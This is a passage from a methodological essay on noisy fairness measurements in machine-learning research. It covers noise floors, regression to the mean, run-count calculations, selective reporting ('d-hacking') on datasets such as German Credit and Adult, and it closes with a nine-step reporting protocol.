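Missing documentation is a wider problem. In *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, Simson and colleagues examined 280 experiments from 142 publications and found source code for only 39% of them. Of the 262 experiments that involved prediction, half did not clearly identify the features the model used, and 16% did not give enough information to identify the outcome it predicted. Ten of the 22 publications on German Credit took the borrower's sex from a column that doesn't identify it.

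Some papers from 2025 and 2026 do better, judging by their answers to a checklist question about error bars. *FairSplit* (2026) reports averages and standard deviations over five seeds, which change the split, the starting weights and the batch order. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) reports the variance over data-splitting and sampling seeds, and *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) gives bootstrap error bars. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) gives 95% bootstrap intervals for its main rates.

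Four papers are too few to show how common this has become. *FairSplit* includes no significance tests, and the audit paper only describes the differences between bias-reduction methods. Separate standard deviations for two methods don't show how uncertain the difference between them is.

### When there is no gap to remove

If the baseline's true gap is zero, a method has no gap to remove, so a lack of improvement isn't evidence against it. The experiment can only show whether the method creates a new disparity.

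Chance also limits how much improvement an experiment can measure. Han and colleagues found an average selection-rate gap of 7.4 points for German Credit by sex. A method that made the model's true selection rates exactly equal would still leave an average absolute gap of 5.3 points on 20% test sets, which is the noise floor, so it could reduce the measured gap by at most 2.1 points on average. On Adult by sex, such a method could lower the average gap from 16.7 points to 0.7.

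A method can get below the floor without making the model fairer. The floor of 5.3 assumes that the model approves 75% of borrowers. If a method raises approvals to 95% for both sexes, the standard error falls to

√( 0.95 × 0.05/62 + 0.95 × 0.05/138 ) = 0.033, or 3.3 points,

and the noise floor falls to 2.7. The average measured gap would halve even if neither model had a true gap. A method that adjusts decisions until the rates match within the test set can also get below the floor, but the match would not carry over to other borrowers.

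The same problem affects broad comparisons of methods. In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson and colleagues tested seven bias-reduction methods on FairGround, a collection of 44 datasets. The methods often changed a score by 0.01 or less, which the researchers take to mean that the methods were ineffective in those cases. For the fairness scores, the baseline may instead have had almost no gap to reduce. Readers need the baseline gap and its noise floor to tell these explanations apart.

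### When the baseline gap is unstable

An unstable baseline can make a useless method look effective through regression to the mean. If researchers select runs because their baseline gaps are unusually large, chance probably helped make those gaps large. The gaps will usually be smaller when measured again, even if the method has no effect.

Suppose that neither the baseline nor the treated model has a true gap between men and women in German Credit. Both approve 75% of borrowers, but they disagree about 19% of them, equally often in each direction. Because the test set is the same, the two measured gaps share some of their sampling error. If p is the share approved and d is the share on which the models disagree, the correlation between the signed gaps is

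1 − d / (2p(1 − p)) = 1 − 0.19/0.375 ≈ 0.5.

The formula compares d, the variance of the difference between two predictions about the same person, with 2p(1 − p), the variance that difference would have if the predictions were unrelated.

Now suppose the researchers try to correct only runs with a baseline gap above 10 points. The table shows what they would find on average, in percentage points.

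| Runs | Share of all runs | Baseline gap | Gap after the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline gap above 10 | 13% | 12.9 | 7.2 |
| Baseline gap of 10 or less | 87% | 4.1 | 5.0 |
| All runs | 100% | 5.3 | 5.3 |

In the selected runs, a method with no effect on the true gap appears to reduce it by 44%. The measured gap rises slightly in the discarded runs, and its average over all runs doesn't change.

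Results can mislead even when a researcher doesn't select among runs. In the same example, a single run has a 27% chance of showing the gap at least halve and an equal chance of showing it at least double, but a paper is more likely to feature the halving.

Researchers can select large gaps unintentionally. They might try several datasets and protected attributes, keep those where the baseline looks biased, and then use the same runs as the "before" measurement. Comparing on new splits removes much of this problem, although splits of the same file still contain some of the same people.

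### How many runs a stable comparison needs

If the baseline gap is stable, researchers can calculate how many runs they need. Suppose they want an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ between two methods at the 5% significance level. If each method's gap has a standard deviation of σ between independent runs, the number of runs per method is about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/δ² = 15.7 × σ²/δ².

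The 1.96 sets the rate of false alarms at 5%, and the 0.84 raises the chance of detection from 50% to 80%. For German Credit by sex, detecting a 3-point change requires 15.7 × 4.35²/3², or about 33 runs per method. For Adult by sex, detecting a 1-point change requires 15.7 × 0.69²/1², or about 8 runs per method.

The next table applies the formula to the standard deviations that Han and colleagues reported for their baseline. The smallest entries are too low, because a few runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation.

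| Dataset and attribute | Standard deviation (points) | Runs per method to detect 1 point | Runs per method to detect 3 points | Runs per method to detect a halved gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 0.69 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Adult, race | 0.72 | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| COMPAS, sex | 2.48 | 97 | 11 | 3 |
| COMPAS, race | 3.48 | 190 | 22 | 3 |
| Bank Marketing, age | 4.27 | 286 | 32 | 10 |
| German Credit, age | 6.02 | 569 | 64 | Half the gap is below the noise floor |
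| German Credit, sex | 4.35 | 297 | 33 | Half the gap is below the noise floor |

Five and ten runs, the most common choices in Hort and colleagues' survey, are enough for Adult but not for German Credit. With five runs per method, researchers could reliably detect only changes of at least 7.7 points in German Credit's gap by sex, which is more than the baseline's average gap. With ten, the minimum is 5.4 points. Even 33 runs would be too few in practice, because a perfect method can lower the measured gap by only 2.1 points, and detecting that would take almost 70 runs.

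Researchers need fewer runs if they test both methods on the same splits. A test set with unusually weak female applicants then affects both methods, and much of its effect cancels in the difference. If each method would need n separate runs and the two methods' gaps correlate at r across splits, the number of shared splits needed is n × (1 − r). For two models that each approve 75% of borrowers and disagree on 10% of them, the signed gaps correlate at 0.73 from sampling alone. Taking absolute values when the true gap is near zero lowers the correlation to about 0.5, so about 17 shared splits would replace 33 separate runs per method.

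The 17 splits would establish whether the methods differ on these 1,000 borrowers, but not on others, because repeated splits add no new people. For two models that disagree about 10% of borrowers, testing on the whole file gives the difference between their signed gaps a standard error of

√( 0.10/310 + 0.10/690 ) = 0.022, or 2.2 points.

A true 3-point difference would be 1.4 standard errors from zero, so researchers would detect it in about 28% of files like this one, however many splits they used. They would need about 4,100 borrowers for an 80% chance of detecting it. For Adult by sex, the difference between two models that disagree about 5% of people would have a standard error of only 0.2 points on the whole file.

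Extra training seeds don't solve this problem either. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) uses language models with 25 pretraining seeds and five fine-tuning seeds for each. It analyses only one fine-tuning seed per pretraining seed, giving 25 independent runs instead of 125 clustered ones. Runs from ten seeds on each of ten splits are similarly clustered, so they should not count as 100 independent runs.

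An equivalence test can support the claim that a method has no meaningful effect. Researchers choose the largest difference they consider unimportant, then check whether a 90% interval for the difference lies entirely within that limit in both directions. For the two German Credit models that disagree on 10% of borrowers, ten splits with 20% test sets would give an interval extending about 4.7 points on each side of the measured difference, so even a measured difference of zero could not rule out a 3-point effect.

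*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* applies the same kind of calculation to training seeds for speech recognition. It measures disparity as the highest group word error rate divided by the lowest. Detecting a difference of 0.5 in this ratio takes five seeds for ethnicity but 94 for accent, because the accent ratio varies much more between seeds. When the researchers roughly doubled the training data, the number of seeds needed for ethnicity fell from five to one.

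According to the paper, these numbers are accurate only to an order of magnitude, and researchers should estimate them for each setting. They would be a poor guide for German Credit anyway, because the test sample matters more there than the training seed.

### Method rankings that change with the data

Agrawal, Bischl and colleagues (2020), in *Debiasing classifiers*, tested three bias-reduction methods on nine datasets, including Adult, German Credit, Bank Marketing and COMPAS. One method reweights the training data, and the other two change a trained model's predictions. They trained random forests and repeated ten-fold cross-validation ten times, which gave 100 splits per dataset. For each split, they divided the fairness score of the model with bias reduction by the baseline's score.

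No method improved fairness consistently. Results varied widely on nearly every dataset, and in many splits applying a method left the model less fair than the baseline. Agrawal and colleagues warn that an improvement on one split can disappear on another. When fairness was measured by sex on Adult or by race on COMPAS, at least one method had almost no effect. In 12 of the 27 combinations of dataset and method, applying the method partially gave a fairer model than applying it fully.

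Some of these failures reflect the choice of metric and the size of the test sets. For German Credit, the researchers compared marital-status groups by false omission rate, the share of people predicted negative whose label is positive. A test set made up of a tenth of the file has 100 people, and a model that approves 75% of them rejects only 25. The fairness score is a ratio of two rates calculated from those 25 people, so large swings are unsurprising. Also, one of the methods aims for equalized odds, which doesn't require equal false omission rates.

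Agrawal and colleagues attribute the variation to a trade-off: fairness constraints remove bias but add variance. They prove that the variance of a measured disparity grows as a group's share of the data shrinks, which also follows from the standard error formula. But the theorem applies to measurements of a fixed model, so it can't establish that fairness constraints make training less stable.

Han and colleagues compared methods that reduce bias during training. They found the best overall balance of accuracy and fairness with HSIC, which penalizes statistical dependence between predictions and the protected attribute. Results were scattered for adversarial debiasing, which trains a second model to predict the protected attribute and trains the main model to make that prediction harder. Strengthening the correction reduced the gap between groups for most methods but had no reliable effect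 for adversarial debiasing.

Datasets with almost no baseline gap can add a lot of noise to Han and colleagues' overall ranking, which combines the tabular datasets by dividing each method's gap by the baseline's gap. The ranking includes the census tasks they had marked as unbiased. In the task about moving home, the baseline gap by race was 0.11 points, so a method with a gap of 0.33 points would appear three times as biased. On Adult, the same 0.22-point change in the gap by sex would alter the ratio by about 1%.

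The FairGround experiments cover more datasets but use fewer splits. Simson and colleagues trained 5,440 models, using five splits for each of the 136 combinations of dataset and protected attributes. Learning Fair Representations, adversarial debiasing and Grid Search Reduction tended to rank well, but their ranks varied considerably and no method was consistently best. Learning Fair Representations sometimes failed to produce a usable model.

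These rankings partly reflect real differences between datasets. Simson and colleagues trained random forests to predict each method's effect from a dataset's characteristics, which explained a substantial part of the variation. How well the other features predict the protected attribute mattered for every method. But sampling noise must also account for some of the changes in rank, especially on small datasets, because each combination had only five splits.

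To save other researchers from testing on every dataset, Simson and colleagues also selected two smaller collections, one of five combinations and one of 22. Their algorithm adds the combination whose results correlate least with those already chosen, so that the collection covers different kinds of behaviour. This rule can favour unstable datasets, since results that are mostly noise correlate only weakly with any others. Checking first that the baseline gap is stable would reduce this risk.

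The choice of metric affects rankings too. When Simson and colleagues compared seven versions of Bank Marketing in their earlier study, rankings by selection-rate gap were more stable than rankings by equalized-odds gap. Their formula for equalized odds compares only true positive rates, which come from far fewer clients than selection rates do.

### Selective reporting

When measured bias varies across runs and splits, it is easy to report a favourable result. *D-Hacking* (Black, Gillis and Hall, 2024) uses the term "discrimination hacking", or d-hacking, for choosing a model because it looks fair on a particular sample when that fairness doesn't generalize. The name is modelled on p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one is statistically significant. D-hacking can be deliberate, but a developer who tests only one split can also do it by accident.

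Black and colleagues showed this with four types of model, all trained to reduce the gap in selection rates between men and women. The table gives the gaps for German Credit in percentage points. The last column is the split on which logistic regression had its smallest gap.

| Model | Average over ten splits | One selected split |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 9.2 | 0.8 |
| Decision tree | 8.9 | 6.3 |
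| Random forest | 8.6 | 3.6 |
| Support vector machine | 8.1 | 5.0 |

Logistic regression was the least fair model on average but looked by far the fairest on the selected split. The averages differ by only 1.1 points, which is too little to rank the models after ten splits of German Credit. The example therefore shows how easily chance can produce a reassuring result, but not that logistic regression was really the worst choice.

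On mortgage applications from Boston, logistic regression averaged a gap of 20.1 points, about twice the gap of any other model. But on one split its gap was 6.7 points, the smallest of the four models. A lender that reported only this split could present logistic regression as the fairest type of model, even though it was the least fair on average.

The chance of finding such a split depends on the standard error. If a German Credit model has a true gap of 10 points by sex, about 8% of test sets will show a gap below 2. A developer who tried ten independent test sets would have a 56% chance of finding at least one with a gap below 2. The chance is somewhat lower for splits of the same file, because they overlap. On Adult, the choice of split alone would practically never make a 17-point gap appear as 2 points.

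Repeated splits can't detect every misleading result. Black and colleagues also trained models on income data from California and tested them in Tennessee. The support vector machine had the smallest gap in California, at 3.3 points, but its gap was 11.5 points in Tennessee, where logistic regression had the smallest. Repeated splits of the California data would not have shown this change, because every split would have come from the same state.

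Black and colleagues propose that developers calculate confidence intervals for fairness as they do for accuracy, record every analysis they try, and register their testing plan in advance. They also propose that vendors give customers a simple tool for testing fairness on the customers' own data. Regulators could test models on a confidential population and update it regularly, because developers can gradually fit their models even to hidden test data.

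They argue that because American courts often require people who allege discrimination to show a statistically significant disparity, a company that claims its model is fair should have to meet a comparable standard. To support that claim, the company would need an interval narrow enough to exclude disparities that matter, since a non-significant gap doesn't show that the model is fair.

### The case for keeping the old datasets

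Hort and colleagues recommend that new work include at least Adult and COMPAS, because so many earlier papers used them. A researcher who tests a new method only on new data can't compare it directly with published results. Simson and colleagues checked fairness papers from two 2023 conferences and found that Adult was still the most common dataset, ahead of the newer census tasks.

Results from different papers may not be comparable even when their datasets have the same name. Han and colleagues list five papers whose reported accuracy ranges from 68% to 85% on Adult and from 69% to 78% on German Credit. They attribute the differences to preprocessing and splits, though the methods may also have given up different amounts of accuracy for fairness. Researchers usually need to rerun the older method on their own version of the data to make a useful comparison.

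A better argument for using these datasets is that the files are free and small, and simple models train on them quickly, so a student can run dozens of splits without special hardware. The same amount of computing might allow only a few runs of a large image or speech model. For Adult, a modest number of runs gives a precise answer about the data, even if predicting who earned over $50,000 in 1994 has little practical use.

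The old datasets are also useful for checking code. A method designed to equalize selection rates should clearly reduce the 17-point gap by sex in Adult. If it doesn't, the code or settings are probably wrong. German Credit's gap by sex is too noisy for this kind of check, though the dataset can still show whether a program crashes. Synthetic data allows a stricter check because researchers set the true gap themselves. More than 50 of the publications in Hort and colleagues' survey used it.

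Using COMPAS as a generic test still raises concerns. Fabris and colleagues note that the dataset lacks several risk factors that the commercial tool uses, and that results presented without context could mislead debates about criminal justice. Because its gap is stable, COMPAS is suitable for detecting whether a method changes predictions, but a successful result doesn't mean that courts should use the method.

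### A reporting protocol

1. Publish the code and identify the file version, removed rows, features, groups and positive label. Half of the prediction experiments that Simson and colleagues examined did not clearly identify their features.
2. Before testing a method, report the baseline's signed gap, the number of people in each group and the noise floor. On German Credit by sex, a perfect method could lower the average absolute gap by only 2.1 points.
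3. Report each method's accuracy and overall selection rate beside its gap. Approving 95% of borrowers instead of 75% halves the gap that chance produces.
4. Include every run, whatever its baseline gap. Keeping only German Credit runs with a gap above 10 points can make a useless method appear to reduce bias by 44%.
5. Choose the number of runs from the spread in a pilot experiment and the smallest change that would matter. Five runs per method could not reliably detect the removal of the whole gap by sex in German Credit.
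6. Test all methods on the same splits, and give an interval for the difference that allows for overlapping data. *FairSplit* reports a standard deviation for each method but no test of the differences.
7. If a method appears to have no effect, report which effects the interval rules out. Ten splits of German Credit could not exclude a 3-point change even if the measured difference were zero.
8. Fix the metric, cut-off and testing plan in advance, and list every model and split tried. Black and colleagues could make the least fair mortgage model look like the fairest by choosing one split.
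9. Report results for each dataset before combining them, and leave datasets without a stable gap out of any average of relative improvements. A change of 0.22 points triples the gap by race in the moving-home task but hardly alters the gap by sex in Adult.
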